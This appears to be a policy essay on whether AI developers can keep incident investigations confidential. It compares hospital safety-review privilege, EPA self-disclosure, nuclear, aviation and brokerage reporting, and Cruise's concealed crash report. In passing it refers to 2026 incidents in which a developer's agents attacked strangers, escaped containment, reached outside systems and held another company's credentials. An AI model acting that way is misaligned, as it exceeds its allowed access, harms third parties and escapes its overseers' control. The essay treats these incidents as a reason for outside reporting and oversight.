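A developer is most like a lawyer, doctor or therapist when it holds other people's secrets. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and an incident report that quoted those conversations could do real harm. This is a good reason to remove personal details from reports. But the secrets belong to the users, and the developer can't use them to hide its own failures, just as a surgeon can't cite confidentiality to avoid telling a patient that he operated on the wrong knee. In the largest incidents of 2026, the company's own agents attacked strangers, and no user had confided anything.

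*Tarasoff* fits those incidents better, with the agent in the place of the dangerous patient. California's narrowed statute requires an identifiable victim in a therapist's case, and OpenAI had one when it found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files. The candour problem is also much smaller, because a developer, unlike a therapist or a priest, has logs to read. Edwards's finding gives developers little reason to withhold information about agents, though it is a serious warning for laws about therapy.

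A developer may ask its lawyers in private whether an incident is reportable, and it should be able to, since the definitions are hard to apply. But a client's right to confidential advice doesn't cancel its legal duties. Under the ABA's rules, the lawyer for the company that polluted the town's water may choose to stay silent in most states, but federal law still requires the company itself to report a large enough spill of a hazardous substance. Society can let lawyers keep secrets partly because it puts duties like this on their clients.

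A developer that cites its safety committee and internal investigations is claiming the role of a disciplinary body, the role in which the professions have the worst record. Girardi bought influence at the State Bar even though it was a separate agency from his law firm, whereas a developer's safety committee works for the company whose conduct it judges. A hospital has a similar conflict of interest when it must discipline a surgeon who brings in a lot of money. Congress responded to that conflict by requiring hospitals to report, and the professions' history suggests that a developer's duty to report should not depend on facts the company controls.

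The most useful thing developers could borrow from the professions is protection for confidential advice, which is much narrower than an exemption for the company. California's reporting rule for lawyers doesn't apply to a lawyer whom another lawyer consults about whether to report, or to what volunteers learn while answering an ethics hotline. It also exempts programmes that treat lawyers for addiction or mental illness, and the California Supreme Court explained that lawyers might otherwise avoid treatment, which would harm their clients as well. A legislature could similarly let an engineer ask a confidential adviser whether her company has to report something, without obliging the adviser to report it or relieving the company of its own duty.

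## Can an organisation keep its internal safety reviews confidential?

After a serious accident, an organisation needs a review in which the people involved admit what they did and somebody works out how to prevent a repeat. American law lets hospitals keep many of these reviews secret, even from the patients they have injured. It does not let them hide the facts of the accident, and courts have disagreed for years about which information counts as part of the review.

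### One fall and two documents

In May 2022 Marietta Gelanie Jones entered a hospital in Paducah, Kentucky, with symptoms of liver disease. She fell while walking to the bathroom with one caregiver beside her, and the next day staff discovered that she had broken her hip. Her illness had affected her mind, so she doesn't remember the fall. She sued the hospital for negligence and asked for its reports on the incident.

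In the Supreme Court of Kentucky's *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (2025), a hospital refused to hand over two internal documents about a patient's fall. Staff had written the first, an eight-page incident report, on the day she fell. The hospital later prepared the second, a 40-page root cause analysis that examined her care and suggested improvements.

Suppose the analysis said the ward was short of staff and the caregiver should have asked for help. If Jones's lawyers could read that, the next caregiver might be less frank. But the hospital can record that a patient fell at a certain time and place without anyone confessing anything. Jones badly needed that record, because the trial judge found that her medical file did not say where or how she fell.

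In December 2025 the court ordered the hospital to hand over the incident report but let it keep its whole analysis of the fall confidential. The trial judge had wanted to release the factual parts of the analysis, but the justices overruled him. They noted that Jones could still get the same facts by questioning staff under oath or asking for other documents.

### How a hospital document becomes privileged

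The older protection is medical peer-review privilege, which states grant by statute. When doctors meet to judge a colleague's work, the privilege keeps their discussions and conclusions out of court. Its scope varies. Kentucky's courts used to refuse to apply it in malpractice suits, but the state's law now protects retrospective reviews of professional conduct there too. The law didn't protect the report on Jones's fall, because staff wrote it the same day, before the review.

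Peer review mostly helps the hospital that conducts it. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year died in American hospitals from preventable errors, most of which came from faulty systems rather than reckless individuals. Hospitals could have learned from one another's mistakes, but they were afraid that anything they shared would be used against them in lawsuits. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can now send its accounts of errors to a "patient safety organization", an outside body that studies reports from many hospitals and sends back advice. The Act keeps that material out of almost all civil, criminal and administrative proceedings. A judge can release it in a criminal case, but only after checking privately that it contains important evidence of a crime and that this evidence isn't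 reasonably available elsewhere.

The US Department of Health and Human Services's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016) explains how the privilege works. A hospital usually obtains it by preparing information to report to a patient safety organization and then reporting it. The information must be capable of improving care. Protection starts when the hospital documents that it has collected the information in its "patient safety evaluation system", so it doesn't have to rush to report it. The Act also protects whatever the patient safety organization develops for its safety work, and deliberations within the hospital's evaluation system.

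Whether a document is privileged can therefore depend more on why it was written than on its contents. A routine staff rota is not privileged, but a list of the same people might be if the hospital compiled it after an accident so that the outside organization could study whether staffing levels contribute to medication errors. A witness's written account can also be privileged, but the witness can still testify about what she saw.

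The Act does not protect medical records, billing records, anything a hospital collects separately from its evaluation system, or records it must keep or submit under other laws. Congress wanted hospitals to produce new information about their mistakes, but saw no reason to hide information that regulators and patients could already get. Without these exclusions, a hospital could make a compulsory report secret by sending a copy to a patient safety organization.

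Some hospitals seem to have tried something similar. HHS described hospitals that kept a required record only in the protected system and then refused to disclose it, and others that put a copy there and destroyed the original. HHS once held that the copy stayed privileged even if the original was gone, but it changed its position in 2016. A hospital can put a copy of a required form in the protected system, but the copy stops being privileged if the hospital loses the original.

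A hospital may not know at first whether it must report an event. HHS lets it keep the information in the protected system while it decides, and withdraw it if the law requires a report. Withdrawn information loses its privilege. The hospital can't withdraw information after sending it to the outside organization, but it can still write a new account from unprotected sources. The confidential review therefore need not delay the report to the state.

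### The dispute in Kentucky and Florida

The exclusion for required records is easy to apply when a state makes hospitals fill in a particular form. Many rules are vaguer about what hospitals must record, and the Supreme Court of Kentucky has struggled with them since Luvetta Goff died during spine surgery in 2011. A nurse entered an incident report that day in the hospital's protected system, the only place where the hospital created such reports. Goff's estate sued the surgeons, who argued that the report was privileged because it was created in that system.

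Kentucky regulations required hospitals to keep incident investigation reports. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), three justices of the Supreme Court of Kentucky concluded that a hospital couldn't make such a report secret by choosing where to store it. They told the trial judge to read the material privately and separate what a required report would normally contain from anything that was properly privileged. A fourth justice agreed only with the result, so the reasoning did not bind later courts.

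Two justices dissented. They agreed that Goff's estate was entitled to the information but thought it should come from the records the state required, not from the protected system. If judges could search that system, hospitals would put less into it. The surgeons asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. The American Medical Association supported them, warning in *Health data vital to patient safety under Supreme Court review* that information doctors now shared freely could end up in lawsuits. The Court declined to hear the case.

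The dissenters had a point, but their solution depended on the hospital having kept a proper record elsewhere. They suggested that a patient could demand one if it hadn't. In *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016), the Supreme Court of Kentucky pointed out that nobody had explained whom the patient would ask or how a court would enforce the demand. It chose a compromise in which judges must leave a hospital's protected system alone if the hospital proves that it has met its state reporting and record-keeping duties. If it hasn't met them, a judge may look inside the system and release whatever a required report would usually contain. This gives hospitals a good reason to keep an honest record outside the protected system, since doing so keeps judges from searching it.

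The compromise did not settle what Kentucky required. A year later the Kentucky Court of Appeals (2017) wrote that the central question in all these cases was whether the state's regulation made hospitals produce or submit such reports. In Jones's case the Supreme Court of Kentucky relied on a rule that hospitals must have effective procedures for tracking incidents. The hospital objected that the rule's examples were drug reactions, transfusion reactions and medication errors, not falls, but the justices replied that these were only examples. The hospital's own policy required nurses to report a fall before the end of their shift, and the court treated that report as part of meeting the state's requirement. The court kept the report open to Jones because of the general duty to track incidents, even though the rule did not require the hospital to send the report to anyone.

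Florida gives patients much more access to hospital records. In 2004 more than 80% of voters approved Amendment 7 to the state constitution, which lets patients see any record a hospital makes or receives in the course of business about an "adverse medical incident". The term includes events that could have caused injury but didn't, and patients can ask about incidents involving other people. After Marie Charles suffered a severe neurological injury, her brother sued and asked a Jacksonville hospital for about three years of such records. The hospital produced the reports that state law required and two about Charles, but claimed the federal privilege for most of its other internal reports.

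An appeals court agreed with the hospital. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017), the Supreme Court of Florida reversed that decision, although the parties had tried to drop the case the day before the hearing. The justices thought the appeals court's approach would let hospitals decide what patients could use in court by putting every report in the protected system. Florida required hospitals to create incident reports and gave patients a right to see them, so the federal privilege didn't apply. The US Supreme Court refused to hear the case in October 2017, according to *Peer Review Not Protected* by the law firm Baker Donelson.

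The Florida justices were right to worry about hospitals deciding which of their own records stay secret. But their reasoning also lets a state narrow a federal privilege by giving patients access to more records. If Jones had fallen in Florida, she might have argued for access to the root cause analysis as well as the incident report. Kentucky's approach better preserves the bargain Congress offered hospitals, and it still gives the injured patient a record of what happened.

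### Why judges refused to create a general privilege

Hospitals get most of this protection from statutes. Other organisations have asked judges for something similar, usually citing *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970). In that case, a federal judge in Washington, DC, refused to give a dead patient's estate the minutes of staff meetings at which doctors had reviewed his treatment. The judge thought doctors would stop criticising one another's work if plaintiffs could read what they said, and that patients would suffer as a result. He allowed for exceptions in extraordinary circumstances.

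Lawyers argued that the same reasoning should protect any organisation that examines its own failures. Some courts accepted this "self-critical analysis" privilege, but it met resistance in the 1990s.

In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the US Supreme Court unanimously ordered the university to hand over confidential reviews that professors had written about colleagues seeking tenure. Rosalie Tung, whom the university had refused tenure, alleged discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that investigates such complaints, demanded her file and those of five male colleagues. The university argued that professors would write less honestly if outsiders might read their reviews. The justices found that Congress had not created a privilege for these reviews, and they doubted that disclosure would do as much damage as the university feared.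 They thought some professors might even support their criticisms with better evidence.

In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of safety committee meetings held on his ship before the accident, and the company claimed the self-critical analysis privilege. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ruled that even if such a privilege existed, it would not cover routine safety reviews. Companies hold these reviews to avoid accidents and lawsuits, and the court thought they would keep holding them even if a plaintiff might later read the minutes. The court did not decide whether an investigation held after an accident deserved more protection.

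An AI developer's regular safety committee meetings look a lot like the ones in *Dowling*. A developer's position is even weaker in California state courts, where the attorney general is suing OpenAI, because state law does not let judges create new privileges. A developer that wants hospital-style protection there would have to persuade the legislature to grant it.

### Lower penalties instead of secrecy

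Companies that check themselves for pollution violations fear, as hospitals do, that an honest audit could become evidence against them. In 1993 Oregon created a privilege for environmental audits, and many other states followed. These laws generally keep the audit report out of legal proceedings but don't cover information that the company must collect or report anyway. Some states also promised immunity from penalties to companies that disclosed and corrected their violations.

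The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the privileges because they could hide evidence of violations from the public. In 1995 it instead offered lower penalties to companies that disclosed their violations. Under the current policy, from 2000, a company must disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it and normally correct it within 60 days. It must also prevent a repeat, cooperate with the agency and come forward before a regulator or plaintiff would have found the violation. Violations found through legally required monitoring do not qualify. Repeat offenders are not eligible, nor are companies whose violations caused serious actual harm or may have put people in imminent and substantial danger.

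A company that meets all the conditions pays no penalty for the seriousness of the violation, though the EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. If the company found the violation by chance rather than through a systematic audit, the EPA reduces that penalty by 75%.

The EPA also defines when a company "discovers" a violation. Its 21 days start when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has, or may have, occurred. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's time limit could have started with the team that noticed something in May, rather than with its leaders in July.

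Some evidence suggests that leniency encourages disclosure, at least when companies also expect inspections. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations to the EPA if they had recently faced enforcement, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. But facilities that had recently faced enforcement may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not measure. Companies may also have disclosed the violations that were easiest to admit. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that self-disclosed violations were more likely than ordinary enforcement cases to concern reporting failures and less likely to concern emissions, which limits what the agency can learn about pollution from them.

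### Did confidentiality make hospitals more candid?

Hospitals with confidential reviews still don't know about most of the harm they cause, which suggests that fear of lawsuits is not the main reason people hide mistakes. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined harm to patients discharged in October 2008 who were on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. The hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only about 14% of it. According to HealthExec, staff had reported just two of the 18 most serious events, those that killed or permanently disabled someone.

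Fear does not seem to explain most of the other 86%. Hospital administrators told HHS OIG that staff had not considered 61% of all the events reportable. They said the remaining 25% were events of a kind staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Fear might account for some of that 25%, along with tiredness and forgetfulness. It may also have influenced what staff considered reportable, and administrators may not know what their nurses fear. Still, promising confidentiality can't help much if people don't realise they have something to report.

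The 2012 figure doesn't test the 2005 Act, because HHS did not publish the final rule implementing it until November 2008. A decade later, hospitals seemed to be doing better. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) examined Medicare patients again and found that hospitals had missed half of the harm, often because they defined harm too narrowly.

The improvement from 14% to about half may not be due to the Act, because the newer study also counted events that hospitals caught through other kinds of surveillance. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals appear to have learned more by looking for harm than by waiting for someone to report it. This should encourage AI developers,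 who can search their logs for harm.

Capturing an event also doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from it. Of the 40 events that staff reported in the 2012 study, 28 led to an investigation and five to a change in policy. In the newer study, hospitals investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events for which there was enough information.

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) estimated in July 2012 that about 12% of harmful events in hospitals met state reporting requirements, but hospitals had reported only 1% of events, according to HealthExec's *OIG: Adverse events widespread, but hospitals fail to report*. Most of the unreported events had never entered the hospitals' internal systems. HHS OIG's 2025 report, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that of the 94 harm events that hospitals captured, only 15 had to be reported to an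 outside body, and hospitals still reported far fewer than required. A reporting duty is therefore not enough if nobody checks whether hospitals obey it.

Failure to recognise an incident isn't always a convincing excuse for not reporting it, since serious injuries such as broken hips are hard to overlook. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that caused major injuries and put Medicare-enrolled residents in hospital, according to a September 2025 study listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*.

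None of these studies compares hospitals that have a privilege with similar hospitals that don't, so they can't rule out that confidentiality makes people more candid. The physicians who told researchers they would report more if the law protected them may well have meant it. The evidence shows more clearly that confidentiality isn't enough to ensure harm is detected, since a hospital with a protected review system can still miss half the harm it does.

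### Applying the distinction to an AI investigation

An AI developer's equivalent of the report on Jones's fall would record when an agent escaped, which systems it reached, and when the company noticed. The developer's root cause analysis would contain the engineers' explanations of why their safeguards failed and their suggestions for better ones.

What the staff knew is difficult to classify. The time of the June alert and the advice to continue the test are events, just as the caregiver's presence was part of Jones's fall. OpenAI might still prefer to treat its on-call staff's response to the alert as confidential analysis, because it is embarrassing and could help a plaintiff. An engineer's later explanation of why she thought the alert was harmless, however, is closer to the candid reflection that a privilege should protect.

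Congress has not given AI developers a legal privilege for internal safety reviews like the one hospitals have under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A privilege modelled on that Act would require developers to send their analyses to an outside body that could compare incidents across companies. A developer that kept its analysis entirely to itself would be asking for the same protection as hospitals without sharing the lessons that Congress wanted in return.

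For now, a developer can get some confidentiality by having its lawyers run the investigation. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court ruled that attorney-client privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers to help them advise it. In a 2014 case involving the defence contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, a federal appeals court held that the privilege can apply even to an investigation required by regulation, as long as one of the investigation's significant purposes is to get legal advice.

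Legal privilege protects a company's conversations with its lawyers, but not the facts they discuss. A prosecutor usually can't read a lawyer's notes of an interview with an engineer, but can ask the engineer under oath whether she saw an alert. Emailing the company's logs to a law firm doesn't make them privileged. If a statute requires the company to report an escape, the company can't refuse on the grounds that it learned of the escape during a privileged interview.

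A technical report can also lose its protection if the company would have commissioned it anyway. After a hacker stole customers' data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant investigate. The bank argued that Mandiant's report was protected because it was prepared for litigation, but in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give it to the customers who were suing. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, had first paid for the investigation from a business budget, and had shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators.

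Good internal governance might weaken an AI developer's claim that its safety reviews are confidential. If the developer promises, in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, to conduct a technical investigation after every incident, a court could easily see the investigation as ordinary business rather than preparation for a lawsuit.

Having lawyers request a safety review may not keep it confidential everywhere. Florida's highest court had said that Amendment 7 did not expressly affect attorney-client privilege, according to Holland & Knight (2017). In *Edwards v. Thomas* (2017), it still ordered a hospital to hand over outside reviews that the hospital's lawyers had requested.

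A sensible developer might run two investigations, one in which engineers write an ordinary account of the incident and another in which lawyers conduct privileged interviews. This would resemble the two documents about Jones's fall, and it would be fair as long as the engineers' account was complete. But the lawyers might take over on the first day and write the only detailed timeline. Kentucky's judges can look inside a hospital's protected system if the required record is missing, but SB 53 requires only a short report and specifies no other record of the incident that a developer must keep outside the lawyers' files.

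The present rules can also discourage a developer that wants to be open. In most federal courts, a company that voluntarily gives its lawyers' report to a government agency loses the privilege against everyone else, including people who are suing it. The 2005 Act avoids this problem for hospitals by keeping their material privileged after most permitted disclosures. Maine goes further and requires hospitals to send the state their root cause analyses of the most serious events. State law keeps those analyses confidential and privileged, so hospitals don't have to give them to patients' lawyers.

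## How do self-regulating industries report to government?

Hospitals that want a federal privilege must send their safety analyses to an outside body. American nuclear plant operators went further and set up a private organisation that inspects all their plants. It is in some ways more demanding than the government's inspectors, but the plants must still phone the government within hours of a serious fault. Airlines and stockbrokers also have private or confidential safety arrangements and must still file reports, so self-regulation doesn't normally excuse an industry from reporting.

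### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident did little harm to anyone's health, but a presidential commission concluded that obeying the government's rules was not enough to keep plants safe. It told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that every US utility with a nuclear plant has joined, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

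INPO sends teams to evaluate each plant against standards higher than the legal minimum. The team writes a confidential report, the utility replies in writing about each weakness, and the next team checks what the utility did about those weaknesses. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (GAO, 1991), a study by Congress's auditors, found that these visits took place about every 17 months. INPO also collects accounts of faults and near misses and sends the lessons to all its members.

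INPO has no legal power over the utilities and relies mainly on pressure from other members. It also has some financial influence, because insurers consider its standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology credited INPO's work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Federal rules also became stricter after Three Mile Island, which may explain part of the improvement.

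INPO's officials gave GAO several reasons for keeping the evaluations secret. Plant staff might tell INPO less if the public could read what they said. Publication would also push INPO into acting as a regulator, when its job is to encourage and help the utilities. And because INPO judges plants against an ideal, even a good plant's report is a list of shortcomings. If newspapers printed those lists, a utility might prefer to aim for the legal minimum, which it could be sure of meeting. This last reason is a good one and would apply to any AI developer that invited outsiders to hold it to a standard higher than the law's.

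### What a nuclear plant must tell the government

None of this replaces the plant's duty to report to the NRC. The Code of Federal Regulations sets the first deadlines in *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.72) and requires a later written report under 10 CFR 50.73.

| Deadline | Examples of what the plant must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency, or departs from its licensed operating limits to deal with one |
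| 4 hours | The operating limits force a shutdown; the reactor's protection system trips unexpectedly; the company plans a news release about a safety event |
| 8 hours | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded; a fault could have prevented a safe shutdown; a contaminated person goes to hospital |
| 60 days | A written account of most of these events, and of some less urgent ones |

Many of these events harm nobody. A plant must report a fault that "could have prevented" a safety system from working, even if the system wasn't needed at the time. By contrast, California's SB 53 mostly requires reports only after an injury or a catastrophe.

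The rule also treats tests sensibly. A plant need not report that a safety system switched on if this was part of a "pre-planned sequence during testing", but it must report the event if the system switched on unexpectedly during the same test. SB 53 also excludes some behaviour during tests, but doesn't require developers to write down beforehand what they expect to happen.

While an event continues, the plant must immediately report any worsening, the results of its assessments and any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". This requirement directly contradicts the competence argument, the claim that insiders should work out what an incident means before telling anyone. Nuclear operators know far more about their own plants than the NRC does, but the law still requires them to report before they understand what is happening.

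The written report is much more detailed than the "short and plain statement" SB 53 requires. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* requires the company to explain what happened clearly enough for an expert who has never seen the plant to understand. The company must also give the causes, including human errors, and say how it discovered each failure, what it will change and whether anything similar has happened there before. The NRC can demand more information about complex or significant events, and the public can read the reports. Companies must report events they discover up to three years after they happened. A similar rule for AI would cover whatever OpenAI finds in its search of records going back to November 2025.

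A long list of reportable events can produce a lot of useless paperwork. The NRC's *Reporting requirements for nuclear power reactors and independent spent fuel storage installations* (2000) cut back reports of events with little or no safety significance. The regulator could do this with some confidence because it had spent years reading such reports.

INPO's confidential reviews and the compulsory reports overlap, since an INPO team may find a fault that the plant should have reported. In 1990 the NRC told its inspectors to read each plant's INPO evaluation and check that the utility had reported every significant safety issue in it. The inspectors could not keep the evaluation, copy it or base regulatory action on it, according to GAO. This arrangement helps keep the reviews frank and makes it harder for a plant to use them to hide a fault.

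### *Critical Mass* and the secrecy of INPO's reports

INPO also gives the NRC its analyses of significant events, on condition that the agency doesn't publish them. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a nuclear safety campaign group, requested copies under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, and the group sued. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the agency by seven votes to four.

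The majority distinguished between information that companies must give the government and information they volunteer. If the government publishes information it can demand, it can demand it again next time, but a company that volunteered information may stop doing so. The majority therefore held that volunteered commercial information is confidential if its owner would not customarily release it to the public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the US Supreme Court the following year, objected in dissent that companies could make a whole category of information confidential by withholding it for long enough. In 2019 the Supreme Court made it easier to keep some compulsory submissions confidential too, so the distinction now matters less.

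The campaigners alleged that the NRC had planned much wider compulsory reporting, but dropped the plan when INPO offered to run a voluntary system and share the results. The majority did not decide whether this was true. It held that the Freedom of Information Act doesn't require an agency to collect information in the way that would maximize public disclosure.

GAO had already found a smaller example of the same problem. The NRC issued about 90 public notices a year to warn plants about safety problems. In about a dozen cases over two years, it dropped a planned notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One dropped notice concerned relief valves that three plants had set incorrectly. Without it, the public did not learn that the NRC thought the problem might affect other reactors. GAO recommended issuing the notices anyway. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007)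 with INPO only partly met this recommendation, stating that a private warning could not be the sole reason for dropping a public one.

Much of the factual information about these events was still public because the plants had to report them separately. If AI developers shared incidents only within a private group, nobody outside it would have even this factual information.

### How reliance on the industry can weaken the regulator

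The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had a private reviewer, a public regulator and strict reporting rules, and still came close to disaster. In late 2001 the NRC let the plant postpone a shutdown during which its reactor would be inspected for cracked tubes. The following March, workers found that leaks from the tubes had corroded a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. No radiation escaped, but GAO called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

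The owner, FirstEnergy, had misled the NRC about the state of the plant. It paid the agency more than $5 million and paid another $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* reported that prosecutors also charged three men with falsely assuring the NRC that earlier inspections made it safe to keep the plant running. Juries later convicted two of them. The NRC had also been too trusting, and no reporting rule could have fixed that.

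A regulator may be tempted to inspect less when the industry inspects itself well. In 1982 the NRC cut a programme of special management inspections from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. In March 2026 it voted for changes that will help cut its routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Plants will also lead their own security drills by 2028 while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

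The NRC argues that plants have improved since 2000 and that many inspections found little. This is reasonable, though an inspection that finds nothing may still have encouraged the plant's operator to follow the rules. Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (2026) quotes an NRC employee who said that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems. Allison MacFarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed out that self-inspections had overlooked safety problems before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

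Reducing inspections now is also awkward because INPO may not cover the next generation of reactors. Nieh has justified the reduction partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. But only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, according to Camacho. Several of the others said they might join later.

Although the NRC reduced inspections, its notification rules for existing plants remained in force in July 2026. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants* also requires plants licensed under newer rules to notify the NRC, so a start-up must report even if it doesn't join INPO.

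### Accidents and confessions in aviation

An airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, when one of its aircraft crashes. It must do the same for certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), regulates airlines.

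A crash in December 1974 led to the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists alongside these duties. A TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. United had done everything right by the standard of the sufficiency argument, the claim that an outside report adds little if the company fixes the problem.

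The FAA began a confidential reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over the scheme the next year. NASA removes identifying details from ordinary reports and publishes the lessons.

A pilot who reports gets limited immunity. The FAA can't use the report against her. If it learns of her mistake another way, such as from radar, it can put the violation on her record. But it won't fine her or suspend her licence as long as the mistake was inadvertent, she reported it within ten days, and the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover accidents, crimes, or conduct that suggests she isn't competent to fly. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

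The immunity protects the person who admits a mistake, but the airline must still report accidents. The immunity also gives pilots a reason to report a mistake soon, before they know whether anyone else has noticed it.

Wei and Heim found that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers, including mechanics, flight attendants and air traffic controllers. They cite an estimate that the FAA's records include 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of those reports and added details to another 7%. Few people are ashamed of hitting an animal, however, so reporting rates for human error may be much lower.

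### Boeing and the limits of delegated oversight

The FAA has never employed enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. This saves money and uses the people who know the aircraft best, but those employees represent the regulator while working for the company it regulates.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information about MCAS from the FAA. Boeing's tests had suggested that the result could be catastrophic if pilots took more than ten seconds to respond. Some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew this, but the committee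 found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

Boeing's handling of a smaller fault shows why a company's conclusion that a fault is harmless is a poor reason not to report it. In 2017 Boeing's engineers discovered that a cockpit alert meant to tell pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. The company reviewed the fault internally, perhaps honestly, and decided that it did not affect safety and that the repair could wait for a later software update. By Boeing's own account, its senior leaders did not hear about the fault until after the first crash, and the company told the FAA only after that. Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the crash, partly because the alert could have helped mechanics find the bad sensor.

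In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. Most of that was compensation for airlines and victims' families.

Congress had changed the law a month earlier to require manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, including systems that can move the aircraft without the pilot's command. The FAA must now approve the individual manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with them. Congress also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' staff. It kept delegation, probably because the FAA could not have done the work alone.

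### A private regulator with a government supervisor

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator of American stockbrokers, has much more power than INPO. It is a nonprofit that writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join.

FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which inspects it, hears appeals from its punishments and must approve most of its rules. The Constitution may require this supervision. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because the court thought a private body probably can't lawfully exercise that much government power unsupervised.

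Under FINRA's Rule 4530, a firm must report a significant violation of securities law within 30 days of concluding that it has committed one. The deadline also applies if the firm "reasonably should have concluded" that it had, so a firm can't avoid reporting by never finishing its internal investigation. The rule is aimed at violations with a widespread effect and at serious failures of a firm's systems, not at minor breaches. FINRA may reduce a penalty for a firm that reports its own misconduct, but only if the firm does more than the rule requires.

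Two layers of supervision don't guarantee that anyone will act on a warning. Allen Stanford ran a $7 billion fraud through a bank in Antigua, and an American brokerage that he owned sold the bank's certificates. FINRA's own review found that it had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The SEC's inspector general found that officials in its Texas office had suspected fraud since 1997. The authorities did not shut Stanford down until 2009.

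### Cruise leaves out the worst part

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash within a day and update the report later. Its reports described the collision but left out the dragging, which revealed a fault in the software. Cruise's staff also met several regulators the next day and played them a video. According to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, the staff relied on the video to show the dragging instead of describing it, but a poor internet connection sometimes kept viewers from seeing all of it. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The firm blamed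 bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them.

Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties for its reporting: $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency, $112,500 to a California commission, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. Losing its permits did Cruise more harm. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise never recovered, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

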